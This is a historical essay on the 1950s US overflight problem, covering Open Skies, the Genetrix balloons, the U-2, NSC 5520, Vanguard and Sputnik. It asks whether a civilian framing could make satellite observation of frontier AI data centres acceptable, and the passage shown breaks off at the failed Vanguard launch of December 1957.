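# Vanguard and AI data centres: can civilian framing make satellite monitoring acceptable?

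## What was the overflight problem, and why compare it with AI data centres?

The overflight problem was the legal and diplomatic difficulty the United States faced in the 1950s in trying to see what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet government kept most of the country closed to foreigners, and international law gave it control of the air above its land. The United States therefore had to ask permission for overflight, the passage of an aircraft, balloon or satellite over another state's territory, or hide it. In July 1955 the White House announced a small scientific satellite, later named Vanguard, partly because officials thought a harmless satellite passing overhead would make later spy satellites easier to accept.

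A similar problem may be forming around the largest AI data centres. Some governments and researchers want to know where these sites are and how much computing they hold, while the states and companies that run them have reasons to dislike the attention. Satellites can already photograph the buildings, but whether anyone would accept regular observation as a way of checking promises about AI is a political question. The 1955 plan was an early attempt to settle such a question by flying a civilian satellite first.

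### Who controls the air, and how far up

The law was clear near the ground. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, summarises Article 1 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) as recognising that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". A 1919 convention signed in Paris had taken the same position. The Soviet Union had not joined the Chicago Convention, but it claimed the same right in its 1935 Air Code. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* (1962), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, found no state that had ever challenged the claim.

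Nobody had settled where airspace stopped. Terrill (1999) points out in *The Air Force Role in Developing International Outer Space Law* that the delegates in Paris and Chicago did not discuss outer space. A state's control might therefore end at some height or extend upward without limit. That hardly mattered while nothing flew very high. But an American two-stage rocket reached 250 miles in February 1949, according to NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of the satellite programme, and engineers were already designing objects that would stay in orbit. In 1951 John Cobb Cooper, a law professor at McGill University who had served on the American delegation for the 1944 talks, published an article on high-altitude flight and sovereignty. Other lawyers took up his question and began to call for a treaty setting a boundary between airspace and outer space.

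The US Air Force did not want that treaty. According to Terrill, it persuaded the American government to oppose such proposals at ICAO, arguing that law should be based on what states actually did in space rather than on jurists' theories. Leaving the upper limit of national airspace undefined suited the United States because it expected to fly above that limit.

### A closed country

The United States wanted to observe Soviet territory because it feared a surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) recounts that American intelligence analysts soon warned of a possible, though limited, nuclear attack without notice. Hydrogen bombs followed between 1952 and 1954. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, belonged to a generation of leaders marked by Pearl Harbor, and as a wartime commander he had learned what aerial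 photographs could reveal.

He had few photographs of the Soviet Union. Hall describes intelligence officers going through captured German documents because they had nothing newer. Estimates relied partly on guesswork, which was sometimes badly wrong. In 1955 observers reported more than 30 new Soviet heavy bombers around an air show, but they had seen the same ten aircraft circle out of sight and come back. Members of Congress demanded inquiries into whether the United States was falling behind.

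Only the Soviet side was secretive. No American could buy an air ticket in Moscow and learn about the whole of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower remarked in October 1956 that a Russian could buy one in New York and learn about the whole of America, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for the Record* (1956).

### Open Skies, balloons and the U-2

Eisenhower first sought Soviet consent, which would have removed the legal problem entirely. At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange information about their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them, an offer that became known as Open Skies. He explained the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, at the buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records the response as "100 percent negative".

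Khrushchev politely rejected the plan. He argued that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He wanted armaments reduced, and said the plan would leave them as they were and might even let them grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs. Both Russians replied that this was true in wartime. The State Department's *U-2 Incident* describes the refusal as part of a settled Soviet policy of rejecting international inspection in any form. Since the Americans were asking permission, Khrushchev's objection was to the inspection itself and had little to do with sovereignty.

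Meanwhile, the Air Force was preparing to survey the Soviet bloc without permission. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, had designed a balloon operation, later code-named Genetrix. Its purpose, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was to make up for missing photographic and weather intelligence on the bloc. The State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* described the plan to American ambassadors. It called for about 2,700 balloons, 2,500 with cameras and 200 with equipment for intercepting electronic signals. They would drift east at 40,000 to 80,000 feet until crews could recover them over the western Pacific. The ambassadors would also receive a cover story to give local officials and the press when Washington authorised it.

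Launches began in January 1956. Officials told the public that the balloons were gathering weather data in connection with the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide research programme due to run from July 1957 to December 1958. The Air Force launched 516 balloons, recovered 46 payloads and got useful photographs from 34 of them. Many of the other balloons drifted off course or came down early, and hostile aircraft shot some down.

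The political result was worse than the photographic one. CAFE's essay *The Ownership of the Upper Air* traces the affair through the newspapers of the time. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, protested early in February at "a gross violation of Soviet airspace". John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters that ownership of the upper air was "a disputable question", and that a camera would catch anything significant on the ground only by accident. Soviet officials then displayed more than fifty captured balloons in Moscow. In a second note, Gromyko pointed out that none of them carried an instrument for measuring pressure, temperature or humidity, and he offered to exhibit them in New York, Washington, London or Paris. By then Eisenhower had stopped the launches. When the Air Force proposed a higher-flying balloon a few weeks later, he said he was not interested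 in any more balloons.

The U-2 was supposed to avoid all this by flying higher. This CIA reconnaissance aircraft, which also had a weather-research cover story, cruised near 70,000 feet, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters. The CIA had also assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar would barely detect it, but he had doubts. The first flight over the Soviet Union took place on 4 July 1956. The next day, he ordered the flights to stop as soon as there was any sign that the Soviets had discovered or tracked one (Goodpaster, 1956, *Memorandum for the Record*).

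*Soviet Note No. 23* (1956), which the Soviet Embassy delivered on 10 July, said the first flight passed over Minsk, Vilnius, Kaunas and Kaliningrad, reached 320 kilometres into Soviet territory and stayed there for an hour and 32 minutes. It misidentified the aircraft as a twin-engine bomber but correctly described the flight's purpose as reconnaissance. Two days later, the Soviet government raised the matter with the president of the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956).

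Eisenhower suspended the flights, although the pictures were excellent. They showed none of the new heavy bombers at any of the nine bases photographed, which largely ended the fear that the Soviet Union was ahead. In October, still undecided, he told his advisers that the flights looked provocative to the rest of the world and seemed to violate sovereignty. He valued the intelligence, but thought it might not justify the harm. Dulles found it hard to see how the United States could justify the flights if challenged.

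The programme nevertheless continued intermittently until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived and stood trial. The affair wrecked a summit in Paris that month, and *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* says it also contributed to the later collapse of East-West disarmament talks.

### How silence becomes law

States make international law themselves, by signing treaties and by behaving in a certain way for long enough. The statute of the International Court of Justice calls this second source custom, "a general practice accepted as law". Roughly, one state does something openly, and other states know about it and could object but don't. The first state keeps doing it, others start doing it too, and eventually governments treat it as a right.

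Lawyers call the silence in the middle acquiescence. It counts only if the silent state knew what was happening and had some reason to object. A protest breaks the chain, which is why governments keep sending protest notes that they don't expect to achieve much. The Soviet Union used such notes to preserve its claim to its airspace. Another State Department *Editorial Note* records that in March 1958, for example, the Soviet ambassador formally complained about a single American jet that had allegedly crossed the Pacific coast.

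Secret flights cannot help create customary law, because other states cannot accept a practice that the state responsible denies. The U-2 flights may even have strengthened the rule against overflight that they broke. After Powers was shot down, the United States did not protest the shooting or his trial. At the Security Council, it cited Soviet secrecy and the danger of surprise attack, but never claimed a legal right to fly over the country. *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents* treats that silence as further evidence that a state's sovereignty over its airspace extends at least as high as a U-2 flies. By its count, at least seven of the Council's eleven members seemed to agree.

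The same comment contrasts this with the case of an American RB-47 aircraft that Soviet forces shot down two months later over the Barents Sea. That time the United States protested loudly, insisting that the aircraft had stayed outside Soviet airspace. Both aircraft had been on intelligence missions, so the location made the difference. The Soviet Union had apparently never objected on legal grounds to foreign aircraft observing its territory from over the high seas. Its legal complaint was about passage through its airspace, whereas Khrushchev objected at Geneva to overhead observation, which means collecting images or other measurements from above. A rule permitting passage would not obviously answer that objection.

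No state had an established claim at orbital height, so the first satellites to cross borders without protest could start a practice in favour of what American planners called "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any state without its consent. Tang, writing on the boundary of airspace, argues that the lack of protest at the IGY satellites has "perhaps" created a customary rule. This caution is reasonable because those satellites flew for peaceful and scientific purposes, and a government that allows a satellite to study the upper atmosphere has not clearly agreed to let one photograph its territory.

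### Civilian framing, cover stories and open dual use

Vanguard and the weather balloons were both attached to the IGY and both served a military interest, but only Vanguard was an example of civilian framing, in which a government presents a programme by its real civilian purpose while the programme also serves a security purpose, stated or not. Scientists had wanted such a satellite for years. The July 1955 announcement truthfully described it as an American contribution to the IGY, but left out the hope that it would set a legal precedent.

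The cover story for Genetrix was that it was a weather research programme. This was partly true, because the Air Force did want weather intelligence. But anyone who opened a captured gondola could see that weather research did not explain the cameras.

Open dual use means declaring both the civilian and security purposes of a system. The US military openly runs and relies on GPS, for example, and drivers all over the world still use it. The three approaches differ in what an opponent can expose. A cover story can collapse quickly. Civilian framing with an unstated security purpose can lead to embarrassment, but the science remains valid. Open dual use leaves little to expose, though people can still find plenty to dispute in it.

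### What there is to observe now

A frontier AI data centre is a site with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running the model for users takes more computation. In late 2026 the largest of these sites draw hundreds of megawatts of power or more. A constant 500 megawatts is about what 400,000 American homes use, and roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

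The case for monitoring AI data centres starts with how little outsiders can learn about the models themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that major powers increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, which risks an arms race. It also warns that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. Computing hardware is easier to check. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Verification means checking whether parties keep their commitments, and the board says it might cover the location of AI systems and their total computing capacity.

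Its proposals rely on audits, reports from computing providers and mechanisms built into the chips. Most of these require cooperation from the party under inspection, and rivals may not give it. A satellite can observe the building, though not the computation inside, without that cooperation. This makes it attractive as a first check, but it might also cause offence. The board expects resistance from governments that find verification intrusive or fear for the security of their systems. It also notes that even basic facts about location or capacity could reveal something of strategic value, a worry similar to Khrushchev's about overflight.

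The two situations differ because in 1955 nobody knew whether a satellite could lawfully fly over another country, whereas by Terrill's account custom has since generally settled that it can. A new civilian programme would need acceptance for observing data centres rather than for passing over them. Khrushchev rejected observation at Geneva even when the offer was mutual and open. It is unclear whether a real civilian purpose can win acceptance for observation, or whether it only ever helped get satellites overhead.

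## How was Vanguard presented as peaceful science, and was overflight the reason?

In the early 1950s, American defence analysts wanted a satellite that could watch the Soviet Union, and physicists wanted one that could carry instruments above the atmosphere. In May 1955 Eisenhower approved a scientific satellite, partly to clear the way for a reconnaissance satellite. The White House announced the scientific satellite two months later without mentioning the reconnaissance satellite.

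Overflight was therefore a reason for Vanguard. It is harder to say whether it was the main one, because prestige also features heavily in the secret papers. Some accounts claim that overflight decided which rocket the United States used, or that Washington knowingly let the Soviet Union launch first, but there is little evidence for either claim.

### Two routes to the same satellite

RAND had been studying satellites for the Air Force since 1946. According to Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, the people working on them agreed by the early 1950s that their most valuable use was observing the ground. In an October 1950 paper, Paul Kecskemeti, a sociologist at RAND, predicted that Soviet leaders would treat a satellite that could see into their country as a serious threat, and perhaps as illegal. He suggested beginning with an experimental satellite that circled the equator. It would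 never cross Soviet territory, so it could test the principle of freedom of space before the United States launched anything more provocative. McDougall's *The Heavens and the Earth* treats this paper as the first entry in the documentary history of the American space programme.

The CIA's *RAND Report*, a comment on one of RAND's satellite studies, however, recommended further study but advised against starting the project. It conceded that flying over a nation could be called a breach of its neutrality. It also raised the possibility that the satellite would come down in another country, which might break international law and would in any case be good material for propaganda.

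The proposal that reached the president came out of a study of surprise attack. In March 1954 Eisenhower told a group of scientists that modern weapons had made it easier for a closed society to plan an attack in secret. They organised what became the Technological Capabilities Panel, under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel's report of 14 February 1955 recommended, among other things, faster work on long-range missiles and Arctic early-warning radar. Its intelligence section, from a group under Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, also proposed an immediate programme to build a small scientific satellite. Hall says the satellite was meant to establish freedom of space in international law for the military satellites that would follow. This order, with a scientific satellite first and military ones later, is close to Kecskemeti's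 sequence, though the panel may have arrived at it independently.

The physicists wanted satellites because they could keep measuring for weeks, whereas a research rocket spent only minutes at the top of its flight. Their plan for a worldwide year of geophysical research, the International Geophysical Year (IGY), grew out of a 1950 gathering at the Maryland home of James Van Allen, who used rockets to study the upper atmosphere. In September and October 1954, three international scientific bodies passed resolutions recommending satellites for the IGY.

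The American organisers then asked their rocket specialists whether a satellite was feasible, according to the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955). After hearing that it was, they asked the government for ten satellites and ten rockets, at a cost of $9,734,500. They expected at least five launches to succeed. Each satellite would weigh about 50 pounds and circle the equator for roughly two weeks, some 250 miles up. The full committee approved the plan on 18 May 1955, with one member dissenting.

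These scientists were also thinking about appearances. They first planned to budget only for the satellites, the tracking stations and a small staff, but then added the rockets, partly because this would help in "clearly establishing the basic civilian character of the endeavor". They also intended to let other countries inspect the satellite before launch and track it in flight. They had good reason to do this even without a hidden purpose, since the IGY depended on countries sharing their measurements.

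### What NSC 5520 ordered

Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development, had liked the panel's satellite recommendation. He brought the two proposals together in a draft policy for the National Security Council, the president's senior advisory body on defence and foreign affairs. The council's executive secretary circulated the draft on 20 May 1955 and asked readers to take special security precautions. The council endorsed it on 26 May, and Eisenhower approved it the next day, "after sleeping on it", as Hall quotes him.

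The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) proposed a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, which the Defense Department thought it could put into orbit in 1957 or 1958 by adapting existing rocket parts. The estimated cost was about $20 million, including $10 million to $15 million for launch vehicles, $2.5 million for tracking instruments and $2.5 million for logistics. The financial appendix warned that early estimates for new projects of this kind tended to be too low, and by May 1957 the expected cost had reached $100 million.

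The paper gives scientific and military reasons for spending the money. The thin upper air slows a satellite down, so observers could work out the density of that air from changes in the orbit. They could also learn about the Earth's shape, its gravity, and the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer that affects radio signals. According to an annex, a satellite would move at about the speed and height of an intercontinental missile, so practice in finding and tracking one would help research on shooting missiles down.

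The paper then said that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits", and that other countries would notice the connection with long-range missiles. It warned that a Soviet success might weaken non-communist countries' determination to resist Soviet pressure.

The paper's first page notes that the Technological Capabilities Panel wanted the law on freedom of space re-examined. After the passage on prestige, the paper adds that a small satellite would "provide a test of the principle". Officials were still studying the principle's implications, but preliminary work had found no obstacle in international law to launching such a satellite. It was still uncertain whether other governments would acquiesce. A government that protested would be objecting to a few pounds of scientific equipment, which was much easier to defend than a camera.

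The last page contains the instructions. The Defense Department was to develop the ability to launch a small scientific satellite by 1958 without materially delaying other major defence programmes. It was also to look for an international sponsor, such as the IGY, so as to stress that the satellite was peaceful. But the sponsorship had to meet four conditions:

- The United States had to keep its freedom of action on satellites and related programmes.
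- The arrangement could not delay American satellite work.
- It had to protect classified information, including how the launch worked.
- It could not involve any action that would "imply a requirement for prior consent" from the countries below.

The fourth condition was legally central to the plan. If the United States had asked every government on the satellite's route for permission, most might well have agreed, but that would have set a precedent that satellites need permission, and the Soviet Union could have refused it to the next one. Acquiescence was more useful to the United States than consent because no government could withdraw it from a later satellite simply by declining to sign a form. The IGY helped because it let the United States announce the launch in advance without asking for anyone's approval.

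One of the annexes may conflict with this. It compares an equatorial orbit with a tilted one from Florida, which would take the satellite as far as 35 degrees north and south. The tilted orbit had many practical advantages, but the satellite would pass over virtually all of the world between those latitudes, which according to the annex might substantially increase "the amount of diplomatic negotiations necessary". If this meant negotiations about overflight, it contradicted the condition about consent. But it may have meant negotiations about tracking stations, which the United States did need permission to build.

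The plan also had a gap, because neither orbit in the annex would have taken the satellite over the Soviet Union, whose southernmost tip, on the border with Afghanistan, lay just above 35 degrees north. The satellite would have crossed India, Egypt, Brazil and southern China, and silence from those governments would have been some evidence that states accepted overflight. The Soviet government's objection mattered most, and although it could still have protested on principle, it would have had no satellite overhead to object to. The plan was therefore a cautious test, much as Kecskemeti's had been.

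### What the public heard

Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, had already explained to the council why the sponsor mattered. In a memorandum annexed to NSC 5520, he predicted that Soviet propaganda would exploit any American success by playing on superstition and fears of a military threat. The satellite therefore needed sponsors who were "least vulnerable to effective criticism", and many voices from many nations to reassure people. If Moscow called the project threatening, Washington could point out that Soviet scientists belonged to the IGY, which had recommended satellites.

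Rockefeller also wanted the offer made public as soon as the IGY received it, because the Soviet Union would learn of a private offer through its own representatives and could then announce a satellite first. He even suggested that the United States might welcome some form of United Nations sponsorship. That suggestion seems hard to reconcile with the rule against implying a need for consent, and the announcement did not adopt it.

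On 27 July 1955 Eisenhower met Quarles and other officials to settle what to say. According to Hall, they agreed to stress the benefit to science worldwide and avoid any link with military missiles. The president's press secretary, James Hagerty, briefed reporters the next day and issued a formal text on 29 July, eight days after the Open Skies proposal in Geneva. *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955) presented the satellites as the American contribution to the IGY and promised the data to scientists of all nations. According to the text, which NASA reproduces in part, the satellites would allow "sustained observations in the regions beyond the earth's atmosphere" for the first time in history. Eisenhower said he was personally gratified to offer scientists this opportunity.

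All of that was true, but the statement left out freedom of space, the hoped-for prestige, the military value of the data and the reconnaissance satellites the Air Force was planning. It did disclose that the Defense Department would provide logistical and technical support, but said that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, would direct the project.

Eisenhower overstated the separation in his memoirs. He wrote that the satellite was to go into orbit "strictly as a peaceful scientific experiment" and that the programme would involve no secret missile information. But under NSC 5520, the satellite itself and much of the information about its orbit would be public, while the means of launching it would be classified. Foreign scientists could therefore have the results and perhaps see the instruments, but would not have access to the rocket.

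The secret text had gaps too. It did not say what the United States would do if a government protested, where airspace ended and outer space began, or why a country that tolerated a scientific satellite would have to tolerate one carrying a camera. The whole plan depended on that last point, and the paper seems to rest on the assumption that once satellites could pass overhead, what they carried would not matter much. Two months later, Khrushchev objected to Open Skies because he opposed being inspected at all, which suggested that a satellite's cargo might matter a great deal.

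Still, unlike the Genetrix balloons, a Vanguard satellite would carry nothing that contradicted the public account of it.

### The science was real

The best evidence for this is how detailed the scientists' plans were. In March 1955 the astronomer Fred Whipple described to the IGY committee's rocket panel what a 10-pound object could do without instruments. It should be a white or reflective sphere about 20 inches across. At dawn or dusk it would look like a very faint star, which observers could find with binoculars. They could work out the density of the upper atmosphere from the sphere's gradual slowing. With timing accurate to a hundredth of a second, observers in different places could also use it to measure the distance between continents to within about 100 feet. Whipple had even considered that a larger sphere would meet more air resistance and spiral down too quickly.

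At the same meeting, Homer Newell of the Naval Research Laboratory, the Navy's main scientific research centre, presented a heavier design with instruments to count tiny meteorites, measure electric currents in and above the ionosphere, and look for hydrogen in interplanetary space. Some of these instruments weighed less than a pound, but the batteries weighed 20 pounds.

The scientists also had a scientific reason to insist on the IGY dates. Observers all over the world would be taking measurements from the ground during those eighteen months, and satellite data would be more useful if researchers could compare it with those measurements. So the committee kept complaining about the timetable, and in May 1955 it told the National Science Foundation that it needed money within a very short time after 1 July.

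The government approved smaller satellites than the scientists wanted. The scientists had asked for about 50 pounds, and their own rocket panel thought a satellite needed to weigh at least 30 pounds to carry a power supply. NSC 5520 provided for 5 to 10. A satellite that small could do Whipple's experiments but few of Newell's, though it could still cross borders. This shows that a satellite could serve the government's other purposes with only a modest amount of science on board. It doesn't prove that officials cared only about overflight, since 10 pounds was also what the panel's technical subcommittee thought existing rockets could manage.

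### How much did overflight weigh?

For thirty years, the public knew only the scientific rationale for Vanguard. In the mid-1980s, McDougall and Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose separately argued that the administration had approved the satellite to establish a right of overflight. The version of NSC 5520 they used still contained the references to freedom of space, but censors had removed a whole paragraph and several phrases. Both historians guessed that the missing text was about intelligence.

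They had guessed right. The space historian Dwayne Day describes the search for proof in The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*. In the 1990s he obtained a complete copy of NSC 5520, which justified the satellite programme partly by "intelligence purposes", meaning the later reconnaissance satellites. He also got the Eisenhower Library to release the intelligence section of the Technological Capabilities Panel's report, which argued for reconnaissance satellites and for freedom of space. Hall's essay had already plainly connected the panel with freedom of space, citing the relevant pages, although Day says it had not. The documents Day obtained let other people check the connection.

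Day credits the idea to Richard Bissell, who joined the CIA in 1954 as a special assistant to its director, Allen Dulles, and soon took charge of the U-2. A document that Hall gave Day shows that Bissell also had the task of "monitoring" the satellite policy from the spring of 1955. When Vanguard ran far over budget, he directed several million dollars of CIA money to it. Day says there is definitive evidence that Bissell conceived the policy, but allows that this evidence may be incomplete.

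Bissell mattered, but this probably gives him too much credit. In 1950, more than three years before Bissell joined the CIA, Kecskemeti had written about testing freedom of space. Bissell's monitoring of the policy also does not show that he invented it. A former CIA space analyst told Day that Bissell may have spent the money to ensure he was included when officials discussed satellites. The payments show that the CIA wanted Vanguard to continue, but not why.

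The administration's actions after 1955 are better evidence. According to Hall, officials stopped government employees from discussing spaceflight in public during 1956 to avoid an international debate about freedom of space. In November of that year Quarles, by then secretary of the Air Force, ordered the service to stop all work towards building its own reconnaissance satellite. It could not even make a mock-up without his personal permission. The Air Force understood that no military satellite would go up before a scientific one. In February 1957 General Bernard Schriever, who ran its missile and space work, said in a speech that the service was ready to move rapidly into space. The next day the Pentagon told him not to use the word "space" in his speeches again.

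Schriever was still annoyed about this in 1985, when he called the IGY programme "kind of a scientific boondoggle". Evidently nobody had told him its purpose. Fear of an argument about overflight explains both the ban on the word and the order of launches. Saving money could explain why the Pentagon limited Schriever's budget, and Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, did think satellites were a waste of money, but it would not explain the ban.

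Kenneth Osgood, a historian of Eisenhower's propaganda policy, and Michael Neufeld, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution, have both questioned whether overflight mattered this much. Much in the documents supports their doubts. NSC 5520's list of a satellite's benefits puts prestige ahead of freedom of space and spends longer on it. In his memorandum, Rockefeller mentions "basically new questions of ionosphere jurisdiction", a reference to overflight, but he is far more excited about beating the Russians in what he calls "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

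The reconnaissance satellite was also years away. When the Air Force chose Lockheed to build it in June 1956, the plan was to have it working in the third quarter of 1963. Killian, who chaired the panel that had recommended setting a precedent for it, considered the satellite a "peripheral project" and refused to support it until after Sputnik. It would be odd for a government to create one satellite programme mainly to help another that it was in no hurry to build.

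According to Hall's summary of the policy, the IGY satellites would establish freedom of space and also serve as technical precursors to military ones, because engineers would learn to launch, track and communicate with a small satellite before attempting a large one. So the words "intelligence purposes" in the uncensored text prove that officials had reconnaissance in mind, but those purposes included engineering experience as well as freedom of space.

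Still, NSC 5520 treats prestige and overflight differently. Prestige appears among the general considerations, as an argument for having a satellite, but the instructions at the end don't mention launching one before the Soviet Union. Officials did turn overflight into a rule, by forbidding any action that implied other countries had to give permission for a satellite to pass over them.

Overflight therefore seems to have influenced how the United States launched its satellite more than whether it launched one. Physicists were asking for a satellite anyway, and prestige alone might have persuaded Eisenhower to pay for it. But neither would have required the rule about consent, and only overflight gave the government a strong reason to hold back its military satellite. This conclusion is only probable, because the panel made its recommendation a month before the physicists sent their formal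 request, and nobody can know what the government would have done with only one of the two.

### The choice of the Navy's rocket

The announcement did not include the name of the rocket that would carry the satellite, because nobody had chosen one. Quarles had given the job of choosing to a committee under Homer Stewart, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* describes the three proposals the committee considered that summer.

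The Air Force offered a 150-pound satellite on its Atlas missile, but Atlas had not flown yet and the committee did not want to delay it. That left the Army and Navy proposals. The Army's Project Orbiter came from the team led by Wernher von Braun, the German engineer behind the wartime V-2 rocket. It would use the Army's Redstone missile with clusters of smaller rockets on top, and would begin with a satellite of only 5 pounds. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed a satellite of about 40 pounds on a new launcher, which would combine two research rockets, the Viking and the Aerobee-Hi, with a third stage that existed only as a design.

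The committee met on 3 August 1955. Three members preferred the Navy's proposal and two preferred the Army's. Two others said they were not experts on missiles and would go along with the majority, so the Navy won five to two. An eighth member, Robert McMath, was ill and did not vote. He reportedly said later that he would have voted for the Army. That would have split the other members three to three, and the two non-experts might have voted for the Army.

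The vote was close and a civilian-looking rocket won, so the overflight plan may have influenced the choice. A research rocket from a laboratory with a civilian staff would make a satellite seem more convincingly scientific than a modified weapon designed by people who had worked for Hitler. NASA's historians think this had some effect. The Navy's supporters apparently felt that the Army's missile agency would make the project seem more military, although they did not quite say so.

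But the committee had plenty of other reasons. All its members agreed that the Navy's satellite and tracking system were much better than the Army's. The Army had proposed a choice of electronic tracking systems, one of which it would have had to borrow from the Navy. The Navy's system, Minitrack, compared the satellite's radio signal at two antennas a known distance apart and calculated the satellite's direction from the difference. It would work day or night and in nearly any weather. The Navy had also worked out two experiments in detail. One would measure ultraviolet light to find how much hydrogen was in space, and the other would look for a ring of electric current around the Earth.

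The Army's advantage was its rocket, which had been in development for nearly four years. Clifford Furnas, who voted with the minority, said later that the committee would have liked to combine the Army's rocket with the Navy's instruments, but gave up because the services were such bitter rivals. In his words, "breaking the space barrier would be an easier task than breaking the interservice barrier".

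The committee's nine criteria included scientific value, tracking, room for later improvement and the least possible delay to military projects, but not overflight. Another criterion was "broad national interest", which the members took to mean a successful launch at a price the country could afford, without delaying the missile programmes. Secrecy played little part, although many scientists outside the Pentagon believed it had counted against the Redstone. The guidance system would have been secret on either rocket. Stewart said in 1960 that some members had disliked the idea of using a descendant of the V-2, but that this had made little difference.

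NSC 5520 is another reason to doubt the overflight explanation. Its financial appendix names Orbiter and Viking as two vehicles under study that offered good promise. If the people who wrote the policy had thought that Orbiter's Army missile would spoil the precedent, they would hardly have called Orbiter promising. Stewart, the committee's chairman, also voted for Orbiter.

Day reports that Neufeld looked for a clear bias against the Army, von Braun or the Germans and found none. Neufeld also concluded that a single vote decided the result, and that nobody knows what that vote was based on. The civilian image could have decided it, but Minitrack could just as easily have done so.

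### Did Washington let Moscow go first?

The more dramatic claim is that Eisenhower deliberately let the Soviet Union launch first and accepted the embarrassment. If a Soviet satellite crossed the United States first, Moscow could hardly object when American satellites crossed the Soviet Union. Supporters can point out that Washington had plenty of warning, that it turned down a possibly faster rocket, and that Quarles remarked after Sputnik that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a favour.

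The US government had warnings that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first. The day after the White House announcement, the Soviet government revealed that it also planned to launch satellites during the IGY. Leonid Sedov, one of its leading space scientists, predicted the first launch within two years. On 15 August 1955 Major General Leslie Simon of the Army protested against the Stewart Committee's decision. He said that Orbiter could make its first orbital flight in January 1957, that the Soviet Union might well be ready by then too, and that American prestige required every effort to meet that date.

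Simon's protest won a second hearing, and what happened there counts against the theory. The Navy now had to match the Army's schedule. Milton Rosen, who was in charge of the Viking rocket, had estimated that a launch would take thirty months, but the Glenn L. Martin Company, which built Viking, thought eighteen would be enough. Rosen accepted the shorter figure against his better judgement because, he said, "we were fighting for our lives". He supported it with telegrams from the main contractors promising to deliver on time.

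The committee believed him, concluded that the two proposals would take about the same time, and confirmed its choice of the Navy. Eighteen months from September 1955 would have meant a launch in March 1957, well ahead of Sputnik. Rosen's original estimate of thirty months proved exactly right. The committee had misjudged the schedule, encouraged by the Navy's optimism. There is no sign that it chose the Navy's rocket because it would take longer.

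After that, the Pentagon had several chances to reverse its decision. Documents from 1956 and 1957 show that von Braun lobbied for it to do so, but officials refused, saying they had chosen carefully and would stick to their choice. According to Day, senior officials also argued that a satellite with a clear scientific purpose was worth more than the stunt of being first. This is the strongest evidence that they put something ahead of winning. It shows they were willing to risk coming second, which is very different from wanting to. In NSC 5520, the same government had warned that there might be serious consequences if the Soviets launched a satellite first.

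At the end of June 1957 Quarles asked the CIA about Soviet hints of a coming launch. Dulles replied on 5 July that the Soviet Union would try to be first for prestige and could probably launch a satellite that year. That month the Defense Department imposed tight spending limits on the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite, an unlikely step for a government about to exploit a Soviet precedent. Hall believes that Eisenhower and his advisers simply underestimated how much a Soviet satellite would shock the public, even though RAND and Killian's panel had warned them and their own policy paper contained the same warning.

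On 17 June 1957, a working group under the National Security Council met to discuss a statement for Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, to make if the Soviet Union announced or launched a satellite first. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik less than four months later.

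## Did Vanguard set the precedent, or did Sputnik?

Sputnik set the precedent. When Vanguard 1 reached orbit on 17 March 1958, Soviet satellites had been passing over most countries for more than five months, and no government had protested. Vanguard was too late to set the precedent itself, which was its job under NSC 5520.

A Soviet launch also helped the American plan more than an American one could have, because the government most likely to object to satellites had now flown one over nearly every other country. It is less clear that the plan needed this help, since there is fairly good evidence that Moscow would have let Vanguard pass anyway.

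### The launches of 1957 and 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 from Central Asia on 4 October 1957. It was a metal ball 58 centimetres across that weighed 83.6 kilograms. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes between about 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south, so it passed over almost every inhabited country.

According to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, the Soviet government originally planned, in January 1956, to launch an orbiting laboratory of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms called Object D. Its parts arrived late and the rocket's engines performed slightly worse than expected, so in January 1957 the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, proposed a far simpler satellite that might still beat the Americans.

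Sputnik 2, which was much heavier and carried a dog, followed on 3 November. The United States hoped to answer with a small satellite on Vanguard's third test vehicle, TV-3, and announced the launch time in advance. After a postponement, John Foster Dulles asked his colleagues not to give out the date, hour and minute of any future launch until the satellite was in orbit, according to the National Security Council (1957) minutes for 5 December. The next day the rocket rose a few feet, lost thrust and fell back. The Daily Herald's headline was "Oh, What a Flopnik!" The Soviet commission in charge of Sputnik had avoided the risk of a public failure by deciding to announce nothing until the satellite had completed an orbit.

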